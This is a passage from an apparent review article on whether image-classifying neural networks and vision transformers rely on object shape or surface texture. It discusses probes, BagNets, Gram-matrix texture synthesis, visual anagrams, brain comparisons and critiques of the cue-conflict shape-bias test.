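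They report a larger drop in the network trained on stylised images and take it as evidence that this network relies more on its shape units. However, the comparison does not appear to be like for like, because the ImageNet network's starting score matches the single-layer read-out and the stylised network's matches the three-layer one.

### Linear probes for shape and texture

One experiment in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured how much shape and texture information ImageNet networks encode, regardless of how they classify images. It used 1,200 cue-conflict images, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant, each with one of 16 shape classes and one of 16 texture classes. One linear probe predicted the shape class from a frozen layer's activations, and another predicted the texture class. Random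 guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes decoded shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before the final average pooling, texture accuracy was higher, at 80.9% compared with 66.2% for shape. Shape accuracy then dropped through AlexNet's fully connected layers and across ResNet-50's pooling step, which discards where each feature occurred.

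When the same ResNet-50 classified the cue-conflict images itself, it gave the correct shape class for only 15.7% of them and the correct texture class for 44.9%. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the probe was trained on cue-conflict images and the network was not. Even so, the output layer did not use a good deal of the available shape information.

The AlexNet result is less clear than it looks because the two tasks are not equally hard. The images come from ten originals per shape class but only three per texture class. Hermann and colleagues held out one of each for testing, which left nine originals per class to train the shape probe and two to train the texture probe. The test set contains about 40% of the images, which suggests that it includes every image made from either a held-out shape or a held-out texture. If so, about three-quarters of the test images used a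 shape original that also appeared in training with another texture, while only about one in six used a texture original from training. The texture labels are also hard for people, who were right only 14.2% of the time in an earlier experiment when told to go by texture.

The 12-point lead for shape in AlexNet may come partly from the test. The lead for texture in ResNet-50 is more reliable, because it appeared even though the test put texture at a disadvantage. The drop in shape accuracy towards the output is also fairly reliable, because the shape task is the same at every layer.

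### Why the two studies can differ

For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Islam and colleagues' estimator gives texture a slightly larger share than shape, but the probes decode shape better than texture. These results are compatible because the estimator weights every unit equally, so it measures whether the layer's activity as a whole varies more with texture or shape. A probe's weights are learned, so it may succeed by using only a small part of the layer.

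Hermann and colleagues also classified each cue-conflict image by the five images with the most similar activations, a method with no weights to learn. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, the vote favoured images with the same texture class in 60.5% of cases and images with the same shape class in 4.3%. Shape therefore had little influence on overall similarity, although a probe could read it quite well from a similar network. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the figures were 12.6% and 10.2%, and most votes favoured images that shared neither class.

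The measures also differ in what they report. Shares must add up to 100%, so texture's share can rise only if the share for shape or the residual falls, whereas separate probes for shape and texture can both be accurate. Islam and colleagues used patterns that belong to no object class, while Hermann and colleagues used textures that do, such as elephant skin. Telling class-specific textures apart can help a network classify ImageNet images.

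Both studies find AlexNet less dominated by texture than ResNet-50, and both find that shape declines and texture rises in AlexNet's fully connected layers. According to the textbook account, the layers nearest the decision should show the opposite. Hermann and colleagues caution that style transfer, which produced their test images, relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images are not independent of the kind of network under test. The same caution applies to the other study.

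### Probes that succeed through something else

An accurate probe shows that something in the layer predicts the label, but that something may not be what the label names. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* for ordinary object concepts, using activations from the first block of the last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

They first trained a probe to separate 50 images with a horse from 50 without. They then ran it on other images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classed as containing one. These false positives became the "horse" examples for a second probe, so its training images included no real horses. They did the same for 147 other concepts and tested both kinds of probe on real examples of each concept. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%, with chance at 50%.

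The two probes also pointed in similar directions. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.62. Probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

This does not prove that the ordinary probes relied on background. A false positive for "horse" could be a cow, and the second probe may then have learned to detect legs and flanks, which horses also have. Some similarity between the probes is also inevitable because the first selected the second's examples. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the concept. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, barely above chance. Pasted objects look unnatural, which could explain some of the drop, but probably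 not most of it.

Scores for probes trained to match the object's mask fell less, from 0.63 to 0.59. However, these probes were initially worse at recognising the concept and tended to respond to surface texture. For "car", the ordinary probe responded to wheels and road, while the mask-trained one responded to shiny metal. Some probes for "building" depended on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

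The result may reflect the small training set as well as the network. With 50 positive examples and a very large number of activations, the training images were always perfectly separable, so many different probes would have fitted them equally well. Hermann and colleagues trained on more images, about 700, and paired shapes and textures at random, which removes the most obvious confound. A shape probe could still succeed by using local shape, such as the rim of a wheel. But they found that a BagNet with a receptive field 17 pixels across learned the shape labels less well than the texture labels, which suggests that larger structure helps.

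The objection may matter most in late layers, which researchers often choose because probe accuracy tends to rise with depth. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations along the probe's direction for "dog", most layers showed a clear increase for the dog classes in particular, but several late layers did not. They take this as a sign that late probes may match their concepts less well, and say it needs further study.

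### Layer-by-layer results for transformers

Recent studies find a similar decline in texture in transformers, which have no widening receptive field to force simple features to come first. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in all 12 layers of four vision transformers, using an automatic method that compares a unit's most activating images with a list of 20,000 English words. Colour words dominated the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Words for textures and materials peaked in the early and middle layers, then declined without disappearing. Words for objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers.

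Training made a difference here too. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of an image, had more texture units than the other three models. But these figures cover only the units whose labels scored above the layer's average, around 320 of 768. There is also no category for shape, so the label "elephant" doesn't show whether a unit responds to the animal's outline or to its skin.

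*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests shape directly in 25 transformers, with a design that addresses much of the objection to probes. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on ordinary photographs to tell whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. They then tested the probe, without retraining, on the same photographs with the object and background each filled with a random texture or colour. A probe that relied on texture should fail on these.

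For many models, the probe on the best layer lost little or no accuracy, which is strong evidence that those layers encode which region is the object independently of its surface. Probes on most of the models trained to classify ImageNet lost substantially more, but they were still more accurate than guessing from position alone. DeiT III, a classifier with an improved training method, was an exception.

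Probes on the early layers were the most clearly misleading. They did better than chance on ordinary photographs but fell to around chance on the altered ones, so they had learned something that was only correlated with being the object. Information about object and background typically peaked in the middle layers, and in some models it declined towards the end.

This result is better for shape than the silhouette read-outs from ResNet-50, but the tests differ in difficulty. Filling the object and background with different textures leaves a clear boundary between them, whereas style transfer covers both with the same texture. The task is also easier than recognising an object by its shape. In many models, the probes transferred almost perfectly to random shapes surrounded by background, so a network may only need to encode that a region is enclosed, whatever its outline. The probes did not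 transfer this way to symmetrical patterns, even though new probes trained on those patterns could decode symmetry from the same networks much better.

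## Whether the arrangement of parts affects the classification

A network can encode an object's layout in its middle layers without that layout affecting the classification. This is partly because, in many networks, the last two steps before the output remove information about position by averaging.

### What average pooling keeps

ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and a linear output layer. For a standard input, its last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 activations at each. Pooling averages every channel over the 49 positions, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. If $\mathbf{h}_p$ is the list of activations at position $p$, $P$ is the number of positions and $\mathbf{w}_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, the class score is

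$$s_c = b_c + \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{h}_p\right) = b_c + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}_p$$

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, point out that averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference. The score for class $c$ is therefore a constant plus the average of $\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}_p$, the evidence for the class at position $p$. If four positions supply 4, 0, 2 and 2 units of evidence for "dog", the average is 2, and it stays 2 when the values switch positions.

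The output layer therefore cannot itself distinguish a head above the legs from a head beside them. Arrangement can affect the score only if units in the last convolutional layer already encode it, for example by responding more strongly to a head above legs than to one beside them. ResNet-50's design allows this, because the receptive fields in that layer are wider than the image.

The derivation doesn't apply to networks that pass their last feature maps to fully connected layers, such as AlexNet and VGG-16 (a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014). Those layers have a separate weight for each position, so their output could depend on whether a feature is at the top or bottom of the image. The derivation also doesn't apply to transformers that classify from one extra vector, called the class token, instead of an average over the image patches.

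### Scrambling an image without cutting it up

If a network ignores arrangement, it should classify an image equally well after its parts have moved. Shuffling square tiles is the obvious test, but the cuts create edges that were not in the photograph. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a method that avoids the cuts, although their aim was to generate new samples of a texture, such as more pebbles from a photograph of pebbles. They needed a description of an image that records which features occur together but not where, and used the Gram matrix. For feature maps $i$ and $j$ in the same layer, its entry is

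$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the activation of map $i$ at position $k$. Take two channels with four positions each, (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying the first channel by itself gives 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5, the second by itself gives 2, and the two together give 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. Swapping the first and third positions in both channels produces (2, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The entries are still 5, 2 and 2, because each sum contains the same products in a different order. If only the first channel changed, the last entry would drop to 1, so the Gram matrix does register which features respond at the same place.

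To synthesise an image, a program computes the Gram matrices of the source at several layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. It then starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to shrink the squared difference between the new image's Gram matrices and the source's. The method has changed little, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses it with a different weighting of the layers.

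When Gatys and colleagues matched the Gram matrices of only the first layer, the results looked much like noise. Matching every layer up to the fourth pooling step gave natural textures that were almost indistinguishable from the originals, though very regular structures such as brick walls sometimes came out wrong. When the source was an ordinary ImageNet photograph, the results preserved small regions but not their overall arrangement. The preserved regions grew as the matching included deeper layers, whose units cover more of the image. A unit that covers 100 pixels can preserve the layout within those pixels, so the Gram matrix loses only the layout of such regions relative to each other.

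The synthesised images also retain some information about position. A yellow box near the bottom-left corner of one source image reappeared near the same corner of the synthesised versions. Gatys and colleagues traced this to feature maps that are active only along the image's edges, possibly because the network pads its feature maps with zeros there.

A linear classifier trained to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right class was among its five highest scores for 87.7% of images. The full network reached 88.6%. Position within the last feature maps therefore adds almost nothing to the classification. The result is weaker evidence about shape, because VGG-19's filter sizes imply a receptive field of 268 pixels at that layer and the images were only 224 pixels wide. A unit there could encode a whole outline,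 and the Gram matrix would keep that information.

The quality of synthetic textures is not good evidence about what a network learns in training. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) obtained high-quality textures from a single layer of random filters, although Gatys and colleagues had concluded that learned filters were crucial after a VGG network with random weights failed to synthesize textures. Gram matrices seem to be useful summaries of texture for many kinds of features.

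How a network classifies the synthesised images is more informative. Brendel and Bethge texturised ImageNet images by this method, and VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%. They do not state the metric, but it is presumably top-5, since VGG-16's top-1 accuracy is much lower. They describe the network as little affected, although its error rate roughly doubled. It still succeeded on most images after they had lost their global layout, even though its fully connected layers could have used position.

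The test somewhat favours VGG-16, because the synthesis preserves statistics of a VGG network's features. The synthesis does not work with the later designs ResNet and DenseNet (another family of deep convolutional networks), so Brendel and Bethge have no comparable figure for them.

They say the texturised images are much harder for people than for VGG-16, but they report no human accuracy. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* found that people could classify some texturised objects above chance, even from the simplest versions, and did best with broad categories and natural objects. Those observers chose between two categories, which is far easier than choosing among 1,000.

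### Classifying from small patches alone

In their main experiment, Brendel and Bethge changed the network so that it could not use the long-range arrangement of parts, instead of altering the images. Their BagNets replace most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so each position in the last convolutional layer depends only on a patch of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network computes evidence for every class from each patch, then averages that evidence over the image.

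BagNets are named after "bag-of-features" classifiers, which counted local features without regard to position and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet before deep networks replaced them. A BagNet using 17-pixel patches reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. One using 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, reached 87.6%, not far below VGG-16's 90.1%.

The strength of the evidence in each patch mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it did not. At some thresholds, the 33-pixel version stayed within 3 to 4% of its normal top-5 accuracy, so it could classify most images by counting the patches whose evidence for each class exceeded the threshold.

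Because a BagNet adds up the evidence from each image patch, one can find the patches that contribute most to a class. Beaks were strong evidence for flamingos and led to confusion with storks, while fingers were strong evidence for the tench, a fish. Text was evidence for book jackets, so BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both labelled a miniskirt photograph with prominent lettering "book jacket". Both also labelled a cleaver "Granny Smith", apparently because pieces of green cucumber in the picture had edges like an apple's.

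BagNets show that a network can classify most of ImageNet without global shape. This doesn't establish that texture alone is enough, because a 33-pixel patch is large enough to contain local shapes such as a beak.

### Whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets

To compare BagNets with ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge first correlated their class scores. The correlation with VGG-16 was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. Any two classifiers that are usually right will correlate somewhat, and Brendel and Bethge treat this result as only a first hint. BagNet-33 and the ordinary networks also tended to do badly on the same classes, but some classes may be hard for any method.

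A better test asks whether distant parts of an image interact. Let $\ell(x)$ be the score for a class, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change that masks one part of the image. If the score is a sum of local evidence and the masks are far enough apart, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\left(x + \sum_i \delta_i\right) = \sum_i \left[\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\right]$$

If masking a wheel lowers a BagNet's score for "bicycle" by 3 and masking the saddle lowers it by 1, masking both lowers it by exactly 4. A network whose score depended on the wheel and saddle being in the right places relative to each other might lose 3 when either is masked and still only 3 when both are.

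Brendel and Bethge divided images into squares and filled every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masked about a quarter of the image. They correlated the effect of masking all these squares at once with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart barely interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. The measure is lenient, because the correlation would be perfect even if the joint effect were always exactly half of the sum.

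They also masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet's evidence map ranked highest, about 13% of the image. When the map came from the 17-pixel BagNet, the average probability of the network's leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50, 0.33 in DenseNet-169 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. In every network, these masks lowered the probability more than masks chosen by four methods that had access to the network's internals. Ordinary networks evidently depend on many of the same small regions as BagNets, but the deeper ones can make better use of the rest of the image.

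BagNets prove that local features are sufficient for high accuracy on ImageNet. They can't show that a network that isn't restricted to local features relies on the same ones, because a different strategy could produce the same labels. The masking experiments test this more directly, and they suggest that a bag-of-features description fits VGG-16 fairly well but ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 less closely. Brendel and Bethge conclude only that many ImageNet networks follow such a strategy "at least in part".

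### The same pieces arranged as two animals

A network can classify ordinary photographs correctly whether or not it uses the arrangement of parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images that require a network to use the arrangement. Both images in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, which form one animal in one image and a different animal in the other.

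The pairs came from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the model estimates what to remove from the current image to make it look more like one animal, for example a wolf. The program also shuffles the pieces into the other arrangement, and the model estimates what to remove to make that version look more like an elephant. The program then returns the second estimate to the original arrangement and combines it with the first, so that the same pieces can form either animal. Every prompt asked for black paint on a grey background so that fur or skin would not reveal the animal.

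The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

CSS stands for configural shape score. $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $y is the correct one, and the bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score 1 in 81, or 1.2%. A network that responded only to the contents of the pieces would give both images the same answer and score zero.

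Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table gives the scores they report for some of them, with the equivalent number of pairs.

| Network | Training | Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | ImageNet labels | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | ImageNet labels | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | ImageNet labels | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% | 12 |
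| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet labels | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | No human labels | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | Images with captions | 77.8% | 56 |

The best networks came close to the score of people who saw each image for three-quarters of a second. So some vision networks can now use the arrangement of parts, but ordinary accuracy doesn't show which ones. The supervised ViT-B/16 scores 76.4% on ImageNet and the SigLIP network scores 75.0%, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagram pairs.

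ResNet-50 solves only 12 pairs, but a network that ignored arrangement completely would solve none. ResNet-50 might recognise the animals from local patterns where two pieces meet, since these differ between the arrangements. The BagNets can use patterns that cross the joins and still fail, which rules out patterns up to 33 pixels wide. However, the pieces are 64 pixels wide, so ResNet-50 could be using a larger region, such as an ear joined to a forehead, without taking in the whole animal.

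A network that uses arrangement could still score low if it has trouble recognising painted animals. If it recognised half of them and its errors were independent, it would solve only a quarter of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues argue that the painted style is not the main obstacle, because even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram images. But a network that ignored arrangement could also get one image right in every pair, so success on single images doesn't show which explanation is correct. The networks trained on captioned web images have probably seen many more paintings, which may account for part of their lead.

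A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.99), so the small number of pairs is not a serious problem. The larger set doesn't address concerns about the style of the images.

Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained in ways that make them more likely to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict, including training on stylised images and adversarial training. Neither of these made much difference to the anagram score. A network can evidently become less dependent on texture without getting much better at using the arrangement of parts.

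### Where transformers combine distant parts

Transformers exchange information between patches only through attention, so blocking some of it can show where a network combines distant parts. DINOv2-B/14 divides its input into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, and in the other, only to patches further away. The class token, which the network uses for classification, could still attend to everything.

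Restricting attention in a middle layer to nearby patches sharply lowered the anagram score, but restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. These results are too weak to support Doshi and colleagues' conclusion that interactions beyond two patches are both necessary and sufficient for the score. Only 13 patches, including the patch itself, are within two steps of a given patch, so the near-only condition cuts off about 95% of the grid and the far-only condition about 5%. Some of the difference would therefore arise even if distance didn't matter. The far-only condition also leaves nearby attention intact in all the other layers.

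The variation between layers is harder to explain away. The same restriction to nearby patches did much less damage in early and late layers, and less in the supervised ViT-B/16. Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention in all layers before or after a given point in four sizes of DINOv2. In each size, the middle layers had the largest effect on the final representation. The late layers of these transformers therefore seem to receive a representation that already reflects the arrangement of parts.

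The late layers also differ between high-scoring and low-scoring networks. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a layer's activations were for three kinds of image pair: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, images with shared pieces had the most similar activations. Past the midpoint, activations for images of the same animal became more similar, and by the final layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces still raised similarity in the final layers, and activations for two wolves made from different pieces were only slightly more similar than those for a wolf and an elephant.

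Across all the networks, those with higher anagram scores tended to show less influence of shared pieces in the last layer (a correlation of -0.70) and more influence of shared category (0.80). The link with category is expected, since a network that classifies both animals correctly has to separate them before the output. The ResNet-50 result matters more for the edge-to-object account because it shows that the late layers of a standard ImageNet classifier can still group images by local content when the whole objects differ.

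How a transformer represents position also makes a difference. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a code for each location in the image. Variants whose attention uses the offset between two patches scored 38.9% with one method and 48.6% to 52.8% with versions of another, rotary position embedding. These networks learned from labels, so supervised training does not prevent sensitivity to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues say they isolated position encoding as the factor, but any differences in how the variants were trained could also have contributed.

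### Scrambled objects and the comparison with the brain

Kriegeskorte's comparison of late network layers with inferior temporal cortex supports the edge-to-object account only if that region represents whole objects. Jagadeesh and Gardner tested this in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022), using synthesised images that keep an object's complex visual features but scramble their arrangement.

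These images allow a stricter comparison than ordinary scrambling. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* notes that ordinary scrambles contain the same visual elements as the intact image but lack the statistical regularities of natural images. A brain area could therefore use those regularities to distinguish intact from scrambled objects, without representing the object as a whole.

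People easily picked out the real photograph from its feature-matched scrambles. To test whether brain activity held the same distinction, Jagadeesh and Gardner built models from fMRI responses in category-selective regions, the parts of visual cortex that respond more strongly to particular categories, such as faces or places. Neither these models nor convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could identify the real object. Noise in the recordings is unlikely to explain the fMRI models' failure, because they could predict how well people categorised images. The networks' failure is less surprising if the scrambles matched features that a similar network computes, as in Gatys and colleagues' method.

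A read-out fitted to a particular image became more selective for the natural version, so the cortical responses did contain some information about arrangement. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues found that a probe could recover shape from ResNet-50, even though shape had little influence on the network's classifications. Jagadeesh and Gardner propose that category-selective cortex provides texture-like features that the brain can use to learn to recognise many kinds of object.

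If they are right, networks may resemble late visual cortex because both represent complex local features largely regardless of their arrangement. The similarity that Kriegeskorte reported would still be real but would no longer support his description of the late layers as shape-based. People would differ from these networks mainly in how the brain then uses those features. Jagadeesh (2022), in *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, suggests that attention and task engagement select and combine the features.

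Recordings from monkeys show a similar pattern. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* measured responses in inferior temporal cortex to objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The neurons responded to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode, and the responses grouped objects by texture more than by shape, to about the same degree as networks did. Networks also resemble early visual areas, though that resemblance is not evidence about objects. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, found that a version of AlexNet begins to distinguish natural textures from matched noise in its second layer. In monkeys, the same distinction appears in the second visual area, V2, but not in the first.

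Other evidence suggests that the visual pathway does become more object-like. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to steer two image generators, one of which tended to produce textures and the other objects. Neurons further along the pathway increasingly favoured the object generator. However, the generators also differed in architecture and training, so the study could not isolate which difference the neurons responded to.

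Jagadeesh and Gardner's comparison may also not hold for newer networks. It used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, whereas the late layers of EVA-CLIP separate different animals made from identical pieces. If category-selective cortex is as insensitive to arrangement as Jagadeesh and Gardner report, a network like EVA-CLIP could be closer to human judgement than to the brain area researchers usually compare it with.

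## Which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

The two images in an anagram pair share all their texture, so they can't show what a network does when texture indicates one class and shape another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this case, which is now the usual way to measure whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture. The paper compares two hypotheses. The shape hypothesis is the edge-to-object account, for which the paper quotes Kriegeskorte and LeCun and colleagues. The texture hypothesis is that textures matter more than global shape.

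### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known image in the study has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the original cat photograph and "Indian elephant" 81.4% for a close-up of elephant skin. For the combined image, its top answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri", a kind of lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%). The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, shared about 0.1%. The same three classes led in the same order for the elephant skin alone, so the cat's shape seems to have had very little influence on the answer.

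Geirhos and colleagues made such images by style transfer, matching the Gram matrices of a texture source and the deeper activations of a shape source. The shape sources were 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, car, clock and keyboard. The texture sources were 48 images, three per category, typically showing patches of skin or fur for animals and, for many manufactured objects, many copies crowded together, such as a mass of bottles.

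All four networks in the main experiment had classified every source image correctly, so when a network doesn't choose the shape class, it can't be because it was unable to recognise the original photograph. The final set has five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, both cues come from the same category, so the analysis covers the other 1,200.

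Ten people classified the images. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds and a patch of noise for another 200. The noise was meant to limit feedback from later to earlier visual areas, because the networks have no such feedback. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, one for each category. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and participants were told there was no right or wrong answer.

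The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues converted each network's 1,000 class predictions into the same 16 categories. If $n_s$ is the number of images that a network (or person) assigns to the shape category and $n_t$ the number assigned to the texture category, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, leaving out images assigned to any other category. For example, Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 15.7% of images and the texture answer for 44.9%, so its shape bias is 15.7 / 60.6, or 0.26. The calculation excludes the other 39% of images.

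People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Several other ImageNet networks also favoured texture, as did one trained on Open Images, another photo dataset. Training ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias to 81%, so the preference for texture isn't built into the architecture.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to go by shape answered much like the first group, and those told to go by texture still had a substantial shape bias. People evidently find it hard to ignore shape in these images, though the difficulty of the textures may contribute to the bias.

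Geirhos and colleagues had first tested images in which shape and texture did not conflict. The networks recognised black silhouettes much less accurately than people did, and the gap was wider for line drawings. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the test images were too different from photographs. The main argument for using cue-conflict images is that they keep more of a photograph's statistics.

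### Silhouettes filled with other surfaces

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran an independent test without style transfer. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with golf-ball dimples or a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19 then classified each image into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

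The result was much closer than in the style-transfer experiment. VGG-19 gave the texture class a higher probability than the shape class for 23 images, and the shape class a higher probability for the other 17. Those 17 were 14 of the 20 manufactured objects and 3 of the 20 animals. The difference arose because the network recognised the shapes of manufactured objects better than those of animals. The average probability of the shape class was 17.9% for manufactured objects and 1.75% for animals, whereas the texture class averaged between 3% and 4% for both.

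The network failed to recognise most of the images by either shape or texture, which matters more here than its preference between the two. Its first choice was the shape class for 5 of the 40 images, the texture class for 4, and some other class for the remaining 31. On average, the shape class ranked 209th out of 1,000. People in pilot studies readily named the shapes.

A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the experiment as showing that networks classified images by texture when shape and texture conflicted. This is roughly right for the animals but wrong for most of the manufactured objects.

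Baker and colleagues' other experiments are good evidence that the networks' classifications depended on local shape. The networks couldn't classify glass figurines or outline drawings, though they recognised some plain silhouettes. When the researchers disrupted the silhouettes' global shape but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed the contour locally and left the global shape intact, people had no difficulty but the networks failed.

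Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks have "no access to global object shapes". But they examined only the networks' output, so they can't rule out that earlier layers contain global shape information that the output doesn't use. Islam and colleagues' read-outs recovered silhouettes from ResNet-50 fairly well, at least on ordinary photographs.

### Whether the two cues compete on equal terms

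A preference for texture is informative only if the images represent shape and texture fairly. Burgert and colleagues argue that the style-transfer images don't, and that the procedure used to test humans favoured shape.

The first objection is that style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, while the shape occupies only the object's part of it. This matters for a network that averages its evidence over positions, as ResNet-50 does. Suppose the cat covers 20 of the 49 positions in the last feature map. Each of those 20 positions supplies two units of evidence for "cat", and all 49 supply one unit for "elephant". The averages are 40 / 49 = 0.82 for "cat" and 1 for "elephant", so "elephant" wins even though the evidence for "cat" is twice as strong at the positions the cat covers. If the background were blank, the average for "elephant" would fall to 20 / 49 = 0.41 and "cat" would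 win.

In 2025, Doshi and colleagues tested how background texture affects measured shape bias by removing it from the test images while leaving the texture on the object. Shape bias, adjusted for how accurately each network recognises shape, rose consistently and substantially across their 86 networks. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one produced by training on stylised images and testing with the original backgrounds. Changing the test images can therefore alter the score as much as training designed to make a network use shape.

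Masking the background removes surplus texture, but it probably also makes the object's shape easier to see by giving it a clean edge. The size of the increase therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the original texture preference came from the background. It also doesn't show that the preference was entirely an artefact. Geirhos and colleagues had included filled silhouettes as a control, and their networks still preferred texture on these, though less strongly.

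Burgert and colleagues' second objection is that the texture cue also contains local shape and colour. In one image, an aeroplane has the texture of many clocks, with their dials and hands, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised a small clock face by its shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their textures, such as a crowd of bottles, can contain shapes at a very local level.

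*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of this leakage. Across categories, networks' accuracy on the texture labels of the conflict images was correlated with their accuracy on images that showed only shape, which should not happen if the textures contained no shape. Accuracy on the shape labels was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so even the intended shape cue seems to consist mostly of local contours.

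The leakage of shape into the texture images is a bigger problem for clocks, bottles and chairs than for animals. A patch of elephant skin contains no trunks or ears, so the cat with elephant skin is still a fairly clear case of texture overriding shape. An average over all 16 categories mixes such cases with others where local shape may have overridden global shape.

The third objection is that the icons on the response screen showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged participants to match the image to an outline when they were unsure. The control with texture instructions doesn't settle this, because it used the same screen. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own human study, but they didn't include conflict images, so their results can't be used to determine how much difference the icons made. This objection is plausible but has less evidence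 behind it than the other two, and it couldn't explain why the networks choose texture, because it affects only the human score.

### What the ratio leaves out

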